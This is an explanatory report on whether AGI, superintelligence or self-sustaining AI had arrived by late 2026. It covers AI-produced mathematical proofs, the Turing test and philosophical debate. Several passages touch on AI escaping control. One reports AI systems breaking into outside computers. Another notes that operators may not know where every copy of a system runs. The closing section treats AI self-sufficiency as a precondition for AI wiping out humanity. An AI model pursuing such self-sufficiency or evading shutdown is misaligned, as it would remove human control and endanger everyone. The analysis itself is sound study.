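The weight slow adoption deserves as evidence depends on why people aren't using AI. If a hospital hasn't tried an AI system because of privacy law, we learn almost nothing about the system. Researchers at OpenAI and Google, by contrast, have early access to the models, know how to use them and have every reason to want them to succeed. If AI still fails them on many tasks of an hour or two, law and habit can't be the explanation. For ordinary delegated work, such failures would be better evidence that AI doesn't meet the charter's definition than any survey of firms that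 have barely started using it. How far AI could take over research at these companies and whether it could run a business of its own are separate questions.

### The Marcus-Brundage test

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, took a different approach and agreed on ten tasks for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
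- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
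- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

AGI Society reports that the two men count success on at least eight of the criteria as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and that Marcus returned to the criteria in his response to Huang.

There is no settled count of the tasks AI has completed, partly because criteria like "engaging" have to be judged by people. Published results bear on at least three of the tasks, but none is a clear pass. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those are far simpler than most commercial video games. It also helped to formalise one proposed proof, but the task covers proofs in general. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed a legal test more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. The test gives no marks to work with an invented citation. Both models could still have failed it most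 of the time.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. The scoring supports this objection, because the last three tasks are beyond nearly everyone, and a system that completed only the other seven would fall one short of the threshold. To pass, it would also have to write at the level of a Pulitzer or Oscar winner or make a Nobel-level discovery, which neither the charter nor most definitions of AGI require. A single system that passed would be hard to dismiss as narrow, but a system could fail the test and still do most people's jobs.

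## Judging results that exceed human experts

The hardest tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list require work that few experts ever produce. In autumn 2026, AI systems began to produce mathematics at about that level, including answers to two problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. No single result can establish superintelligence, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks, but a result can be evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the same system can do.

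### Earlier machines that beat every expert

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules its engineers had tuned for chess. This method worked only for chess, so the win was no evidence of ability in other fields. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades. In a 2020 contest, the organisers held back newly measured structures, and most of AlphaFold's predictions were nearly as accurate as the measurements. No person can predict a protein's shape this accurately from its chemical sequence alone, but AlphaFold can only predict protein shapes.

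The new proofs came from general models, which can also write software or answer questions about history. A superhuman result from such a model adds a very high score to an already broad profile, but it reveals little about the low scores. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for memory storage, and a proof would not have raised that score.

A fair test for superintelligence would use perhaps twenty fields, chosen in advance to have as little in common as possible, such as number theory, diplomacy, teaching and the design of experiments. A single identified system would have to beat the leading people in nearly all of them, by a wide margin and without experts steering it. Some of the fields should be ones where computers cannot check the answers. Nobody has run such a test. Until someone does, superhuman results from one system in several unrelated fields would be much better evidence than many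 such results in one field, because strength in that field could explain them all.

### What a proof checker confirms

Many of the new proofs are too long for anyone to read quickly, so mathematicians rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the *kernel* confirms that each step of a proof follows from basic axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

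Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the one that people care about. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write in Lean that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n \geq 3$. That looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless because Lean would reject any proof of the false statement. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem would be more dangerous, since a proof could then pass every check and show very little.

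The kernel can also have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and links to two reports on kernel flaws from August. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof under close human supervision, so it is sensible to also use a checker from another source.

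Even a perfect check leaves out whether a theorem is new or important, whose idea it was, and whether anyone understands it.

### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow could develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity. In its example, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that gets narrower and faster. This settles the prize question in one of its official forms, but leaves open whether a singularity can develop with no outside force.

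OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". About 10,000 agents running on that model found the proof in 88 hours, and Astra then took 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of continuous work. They produced around 130 billion tokens on this problem, and OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

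People contributed a good deal. OpenAI's staff chose the problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without friction, the staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them that solution. They also used another AI tool, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

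The general approach may have come from people too. According to Scientific American, two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had realised that the outside force might be enough to break the equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were pursuing that idea with AI tools when OpenAI began. Buckmaster says OpenAI used the same approach to reach its answer, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models.

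The proof passes Lean's checks. The mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed it was correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. In September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had verified it completely by hand.

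The proof is weaker evidence of superintelligence than the problem's fame suggests. Fields Medalist Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved, so although the agents finished before the human experts, they may not have been far ahead.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so most of this work needed far less computing than the Navier-Stokes effort.

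The number of successes means little without the number of attempts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI ran the model on thousands of questions. If that means at least 2,000, and each group of results answers one question, the model made progress on fewer than one in five. That success rate would still be remarkable for open research problems, but it would not justify expecting the model to solve any given problem.

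OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

Lean code doesn't settle the matter for the rest. According to Xena, 290 results came with code, but for about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise. By 12 November nobody had systematically checked the rest of the code, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. He had also looked at thirty papers in his own field, number theory, and only seven seemed relevant to him, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI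 a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers $s$ with a real part above 1, it is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}$$

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every other $s$ except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they can be.

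On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. It was about 17 million lines of Lean. A machine-written English version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it was unreadable.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the mathematician, Alpöge, and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge says that near the end it "far outpaced me". He admits that he isn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument.

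The checks on this proof are unusually strong. The people who maintain Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the next day. The statement takes only a couple of lines and was already in the library, where experts had vetted it. By contrast, Xena mentions a Lean version of another Millennium problem, the Hodge conjecture, whose statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks Sutherland ran at MIT. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. He used Claude Code to run them, but dozens of other people also compiled the proof successfully.

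Luke Sernau and collaborators have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). In late November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as open. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not indicate doubt about the proof.

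This is better evidence of superhuman ability than the Navier-Stokes result, because many experts had seen no clear path to a proof. But a first-rate mathematician chose the direction, and how far Claude would have got alone is unknown.

### Why mathematics suits present systems

A computer can check a proof, and a failed attempt costs only computing time. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem. If 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

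$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

About ten of the 10,000 answers will be right, and the checker will find them. Without a checker, there would be no quick way to pick them out from the other plausible answers. OpenAI's agents shared ideas, so their attempts weren't independent, but they also benefited from being able to make many attempts easily. Automatic checking also makes training easier.

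Attempts take much longer in fields that need experiments. A laboratory that could run fifty week-long experiments at a time would need almost four years to run 10,000, and Inc. Russia notes that AI can't shorten the experiments. AlphaFold avoided this problem because laboratories had already measured the structures of so many proteins, but few other fields have a comparable number of known answers.

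Theoretical physics falls between the two. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who also works at OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with Astra. VentureBeat describes the proposal as unverified and contested. Even if Lean confirmed every equation, this would show only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Measurements would still be needed to test whether gravity behaves that way.

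### Five questions to ask about a claim

- **Which system produced the result?** Alpöge's announcement didn't name the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, which makes it hard to compare his result with others.
- **How many attempts did it take?** The count should include the problems on which the system failed. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one.
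- **What did it cost?** A result that took millions of dollars may show what a system can do at its limit, but not what an ordinary user can expect from it.
- **Who chose the problem and supplied the ideas?** AI has helped to solve many of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Some are very hard, and others had simply received little attention. A developer who tries them all and reports the successes will mostly find the easier ones.
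- **Who checked the answer, and what exactly did they check?** In November Anthropic published a proof about VP and VNP, two classes in the theory of how hard polynomials are to compute. Lean accepted it, but its paper admits that whether the formal statements match the intended ones "was judged only by AI readers".

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why all five matter. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard compiled the code himself, which was a sound check. But the agents were translating a proof known since the 1990s, and Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

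### Claims that the singularity has arrived

In summer 2026, before these autumn results, Elon Musk and then Sam Altman said that the *singularity* had arrived. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defines this as the point beyond which people can no longer predict or control how technology develops. In the usual account, an AI repeatedly improves itself until, before long, its abilities far exceed those of its makers. The term therefore describes a process, unlike superintelligence, which is a level of ability. Musk pointed to AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems.

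The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that people may be unable to tell when they have crossed the line. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing them to someone who falls into a black hole and notices nothing at the point of no return. He saw the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself, but thought present systems lacked continual learning, and likened working with one to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

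Gary Marcus was more dismissive, objecting that none of the executives had defined the term and that "we just are not actually there yet" under any definition. He argued that people can still switch the systems off, and that companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired humans. The rehiring is evidence about how well AI does ordinary jobs, but it is of little use in judging whether AI research is speeding itself up. His point about switching systems off is directly relevant to control, though it assumes that operators would know where every copy was running.

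If Bostrom is right, neither Musk nor Marcus could know whether the line had already been crossed. The more modest claim that progress has become hard to predict is easier to test, because people can compare forecasts with what happened. ETV Bharat reports that in August Anthropic said it didn't expect the methods Claude was then using on the Riemann hypothesis to lead to a proof. Three months later there was a proof. The methods may have changed, and one surprise in mathematics is weak evidence about technology as a whole, but few outsiders could have made a better-informed forecast than Anthropic.

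## The case that AGI is here and the case that it is not

Seven months before Brockman and Huang spoke about Astra, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that earlier language models already had general intelligence. Their essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), gave both a definition and evidence, which Huang did not. Two of the four are philosophers, one studies machine learning and one is a linguist who also works on AI.

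### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen and colleagues reason in four steps:

1. General intelligence means enough breadth and depth. Breadth is ability across domains such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth is strong performance within them. Clear cases show what counts as enough, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.
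2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike mind. No person can do every cognitive task, and most experts have gaps even in their own field.
3. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test decides it, but evidence adds up, and the same should apply to machines.
4. By that standard, language models do at least as well as many people whose general intelligence nobody questions.

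Johnson, who summarised the essay for the university, describes three tiers of evidence. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues held that models had reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not need the third. The proofs of autumn 2026 have since given AI some claim to the third, at least in mathematics.

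The second step is the most doubtful. People do have gaps, but mostly in specialist skills. A physicist who knows no law can still remember what she did last week and arrange for a plumber to visit. GPT-5's gaps included storing new memories, which almost every adult can do. The fact that nobody can do everything excuses a missing speciality much better than it excuses a missing ability that nearly everyone has. Chen and colleagues therefore also need to show that the missing abilities are inessential, and much of their essay tries to do that.

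Their definition also shifts. They start from the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, but then require only "enough breadth and depth", which is far less demanding. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects to a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". In the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that they define AGI by what humans can do, yet accuse critics of human-centred bias for including tasks that involve a body.

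### What the Turing test result shows

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. The best evidence for the first tier comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). (Benjamin Bergen is a different person from Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* essay.) Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned in 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

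Some models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. As a check, the researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran 15-minute games with another 205 people, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| AI system | Chosen as the human after 5 minutes | After 15 minutes |
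|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators who are right 50% of the time are doing no better than guessing. They chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human significantly more often than they chose the real people it was compared with. Many reports treat 30% as the pass mark because Turing predicted that by about 2000 the average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a separate prediction, not his criterion.

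The result is good evidence that models can hold an adequate conversation, but poor evidence of intelligence beyond that. GPT-4.5 scored 73% with the persona and 36% without it, although its weights, and so its abilities, were the same. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a simple rule-based program with no knowledge. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12%. One of the more accurate reasons they gave for judging a witness human was that it did *not* know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game may now measure humanlikeness instead of intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

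### An earlier claim and a weaker one

The argument that AGI has already arrived is older than the *Nature* essay. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and much worse than later computers, but it was already general, because people could program it with loops and conditional instructions to do almost any kind of calculation. They argued that ChatGPT and its rivals were also general, even though these models invented court cases and made simple mistakes in arithmetic.

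The comparison with ENIAC supports the claim that these models were the first of a general kind, but it gives less support to the idea that only improvements in quality remained. With enough time and memory, ENIAC could in principle carry out any calculation a modern computer can. Nobody has shown anything similar for a language model, and more time would not have enabled a 2023 chatbot to run a project for a month. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) placed the essay in a long line of premature announcements going back to Minsky's optimism about computer vision in the 1960s.

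After Astra's release, the consultancy Forrester made a more limited claim, that AGI is here but "just barely competent". It deserves some credit for using criteria it had published in August 2025, which describe four stages of AGI. At the first, a system works within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days, recognises gaps in its knowledge, and uses memory and self-criticism to improve. Forrester judged that Astra clearly met the tool-building requirement, because it wrote its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar games. It found Astra's learning only just sufficient, because it ended with the session, and called collaboration "the thin leg".

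However, "within a specific domain under close supervision" is close to the usual description of narrow AI. Forrester may be right that Astra meets this standard, but a specialised coding agent could nearly meet it too. The claim is therefore compatible with most critics' view of what Astra can and can't do.

### Whether behaviour can show understanding

The third step of the *Nature* argument treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces this to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does, whatever it is made of. The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the step in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), comparing Chen and colleagues to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that he has found some. Pyrite would also fit the miner's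 definition, and Feser thinks a simulation of intelligence would fit theirs.

Feser takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that a computer responds only to the physical form of symbols, so it processes the letters of "love" but has no access to what the word means. A program can still produce sensible text if it tracks words well enough, because the words people write correlate with what they mean. Feser compares this to stage magic. However good the trick is, we know it isn't real magic because we know what kind of method produced it.

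Neurons also respond only to physical signals, so if that rules out a grasp of meaning in computers, it seems to rule it out in brains. Feser can answer that human thought isn't wholly physical, a traditional view he defends elsewhere, but then his objection depends on a much larger claim that many philosophers reject. The comparison with magic also works only if we understand the method. Engineers know how a network computes each word, but Leon Bergen, one of the four, says nobody knows why these systems turned out so capable.

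Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, makes a version of the objection at Daily Nous that doesn't depend on any theory of the soul. He describes a machine that looks up its replies in a huge table, which lists a suitable reply for every way a conversation could have gone so far. The machine would pass any typed test without being intelligent, so intelligence cannot simply be the ability to pass. Maudlin adds that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything we know about the source of that behaviour. A glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocer's shop, but it would not be if we knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes.

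The table does show that behaviour and intelligence are different things, but no real machine could work that way. In the five-minute Turing games, an interrogator typically sent about four messages. If each had 50 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, the number of possible sequences would be

$$27^{200} \approx 10^{286}$$

Most of these are gibberish, but some interrogators did type gibberish. The observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so when a model answers a new question well, we can rule out a complete table as the explanation. Maudlin replies that language models show that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being so large. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

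His advice to consider the source is still sound, because we can infer less about a model than about a person from the same exam result, but that is no reason to ignore the results.

Feser's objection doesn't matter for most definitions of AGI, even if it is correct. OpenAI's charter, for example, doesn't require understanding. A system that did most paid work without understanding any of it would meet the charter's definition and have the same effect on wages as one that understood it.

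### Errors that no person would make

Language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, which people call *hallucination*. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't rule out general intelligence, since people also have false memories and biases and we still consider them generally intelligent. The philosopher Elisa Freschi responds that the word "hallucination" obscures a difference between models' errors and people's. In her view, a model picks the wrong statistical association, so it can make kinds of mistakes that people do not. Marcus also emphasises reliability and includes it in his definition of AGI.

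Another contributor to the same discussion describes a more practical difference. A philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and she makes most of her mistakes there, whereas a model gives much less reliable warning of its errors. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get ten wrong. If the first marks 20 answers as doubtful, including all ten errors, her employer has to check only those 20. If the second sounds equally sure of everything, the employer has to check all 100.

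This is a serious weakness in a worker, but it doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns we don't know from people. They reject the idea that AI advances along a single line towards the human level and then passes it. If they are right, we should expect a machine that is intelligent in its own way to make strange errors. Such errors are also a reason to doubt that "human-level" describes any such machine well.

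### Whether language models have a model of the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has long argued that systems trained mainly to predict text can't learn how the physical world behaves well enough to plan actions in it. A *world model* is whatever a system uses to predict what will happen next and what would happen if it acted differently. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to answer "what if" questions. By that standard, a language model has a world model if it can say what happens to a glass dropped on concrete and what would happen if the glass fell on a pillow instead.

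This doesn't follow, because a system may know what people write about glasses without being able to handle one. Todd observed in early 2026 that models still often failed at simple web navigation and couldn't pilot a drone. Philosophers at Daily Nous also complained that the reply ignores John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle's point is that correct answers don't require understanding, so this complaint leads back to Feser's objection.

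Astra worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games and used them to plan, so it has become hard to argue that language models can't model *any* environment. Most recent models also learn from images, so LeCun's argument about text applies to them less directly. But the games had simple grids and fixed rules, and it is still unclear whether the same methods will produce a good enough model of a kitchen. This matters mainly for definitions of AGI that include physical work.

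### Long projects and learning on the job

The strongest objection to the claim that AGI is here concerns work that lasts for weeks. Todd thought the models of early 2026 were worse than almost all people at managing tasks that took more than a couple of days. They could not keep learning from experience once it no longer fitted in their context, which he estimated could hold about a week's worth. They did badly at running a vending machine when someone was trying to cheat them, and they couldn't match children at *Pokémon*, a video game that takes days to finish but is much better defined than most office jobs.

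Chen and colleagues have two replies. The first is that learning slowly doesn't make anyone less intelligent in the end, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. This addresses the complaint that models need far more text than a child does, but not Todd's objection, because both chess masters can go on learning, whereas a model in use can only add to its notes.

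Their second reply is that intelligence doesn't require setting one's own goals. They argue that the oracle at Delphi would have counted as intelligent if it had answered every question correctly, even though it spoke only when asked. They also cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to show that intelligence doesn't depend on being able to move. Both examples are partly persuasive. Hawking's case supports dropping the requirement for a working body, but not the one for sustained, self-directed work, because he chose his own problems and worked on them for decades. An oracle would not meet the charter's requirement of being "highly autonomous".

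Todd wrote before Astra, so some of his examples may be out of date. The general pattern persisted in November, when METR found that models still did worse on open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. A system that ran an ordinary office project for two months, learned its colleagues' habits and needed no more supervision than a new employee would be stronger evidence against this objection than any argument about oracles.

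### Who is moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, a complaint reflected in the title of Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Forrester accuses Marcus of this because he helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI but used his bet with Brundage as the test after Huang's post. The charge is partly fair, since the bet is harder to meet. But the bet was made in 2024, a year before the definition, so Marcus returned to an older standard rather than inventing one to exclude Astra. No one has shown that Astra meets even the easier ten-domain definition.

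The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay in a 2023 podcast episode, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*. They accused the two men of shifting the goalposts themselves, by lowering the standard for AGI. A chatbot that got simple sums wrong was far from what OpenAI's charter had described five years earlier.

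Changing a test is reasonable when people learn that it doesn't measure what they thought. Many researchers once expected that playing chess at the highest level would require something like general intelligence. Deep Blue proved them wrong, which was a good reason to stop using chess as a test, even for people who hoped machines would succeed. ELIZA's result is a similar reason to rely less on five-minute Turing tests.

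Feser, by contrast, comes close to refusing every test. He writes that a model reveals its lack of understanding when unusual uses of words trip it up. Yet if developers fix the problem, he counts the result only as a more convincing simulation, so success never counts in the model's favour. Maudlin also denies that output alone could ever be enough, but he names other evidence that would matter, such as whether the system produces its answers in a way that resembles ours. A critic can avoid the charge by saying in advance what result would change their mind, as Marcus did in the bet.

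### Verdicts under each definition

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest systems of late 2026, with their usual tools.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth like an individual person's | Expert-level results in many fields | Met, if lasting learning is inessential |
| Forrester's first stage: competent in one domain under supervision | Astra builds tools and learns within a session | Barely met |
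| Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI": the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Strong on many expert tasks, weak on long and open-ended ones; no full test | Undecided |
| ARC Prize: any skill a person can acquire, as efficiently | Near-perfect scores on one kind of game, with help from memory software | Not shown |
| The ten-domain test: 100% | 57% for GPT-5; no full score for a 2026 model | Not shown, and unlikely |
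| Hinton: nearly all the cognitive things people do | Weak at lasting learning and long projects | Not met |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | About 16% of freelance projects for the best agent before Astra | Not met on published evidence |
| Feser: a grasp of concepts and meaning | No behaviour would count | Untestable |

The "Undecided" verdict is the most likely to change soon. If someone compared Astra with skilled adults on a few hundred varied tasks, Astra might well beat the median on more than half. That would be enough on a loose reading of *Levels of AGI* but not on a strict one. Brockman could defend his claim under either of the first two rows, but not yet under his own company's charter.

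### When people who say "not yet" expect it

Many people who think AGI has not yet arrived expect it soon. Todd reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", or around 2031. Shane Legg, his co-founder, has for years given a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, meaning AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Morris and colleagues cite a 2023 forecast by Yoshua Bengio and others that AI would broadly outperform people within about a decade. Todd gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029, and thinks fully general AI could follow soon after.

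In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was later, at 2047. Much of the difference is probably due to the stricter standard, since a system could meet Legg's standard years before it met this one. The survey is three years old, and Hassabis and Todd gave their estimates before Astra, so none of these dates reflects the results of autumn 2026. In September, Forrester announced that its own first stage had arrived, and said this was a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, although it had itself expected the stage between 2026 and 2030.

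## Defining self-sustaining AI and deciding what counts as a sign

"Self-sustaining AI" can mean anything from a program that restarts itself after a crash, as ordinary server software already does, to a machine civilisation that outlives humanity, which nothing today comes close to. As with AGI, the term has to be defined before we can decide what counts as evidence of it.

### If every human died

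Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a strict definition in *Self-sufficient AI*. A set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they depend on, is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

The word "indefinitely" makes this very demanding. A data centre might run for a while after its staff died, but parts wear out, so robots would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, the buildings and the chips. The AIs would also have to multiply. At first they could shrink their software to fit more copies on the same chips. Once they could shrink it no further, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build somewhere to house and power them. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection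 against dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science well beyond what people know.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had suggested a similar test for AGI by December 2024. According to Coinlive and ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, he would call an AI AGI if it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans had vanished, given robot bodies to control. He conceded that this is very hard to measure. His definition combines general ability with self-sufficiency, which most definitions of AGI keep separate. An AI that matched office workers at every task would fail his test if it couldn't also keep a power station running.

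Buterin's test assumes the AI has robots, so it concerns only what the AI is capable of. Cotra's test counts only the machinery already in place. Suppose an AI could run power stations through robots, but people still do the work because the electricity companies prefer to employ them. The AI would pass that part of Buterin's test. It might fail Cotra's, because after a sudden plague it would have to build the robots before the grid failed.

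In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defends making deployment part of the definition. She expects AI companies and chip factories to automate themselves within a couple of years of AI being good enough, because production would be faster and cheaper. Anyone who expects a much slower roll-out disagrees with her about something important, and a definition based on capability alone would hide that disagreement. She debates this point with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee recalls the delivery robots he saw on a university campus six years earlier, which worked well and seemed to need no technical breakthrough, yet still aren't everywhere. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty.

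Including deployment also makes the definition easier to check, because outsiders can count robots and technicians but can't observe what an AI would do with robots it doesn't have.

### The link to human extinction

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also stop running, because the power would fail and nobody would restore it. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AIs to wipe out humanity and survive. An AI might still kill everyone before then if it misjudged how much it needed people, or if its goal didn't depend on its own survival.

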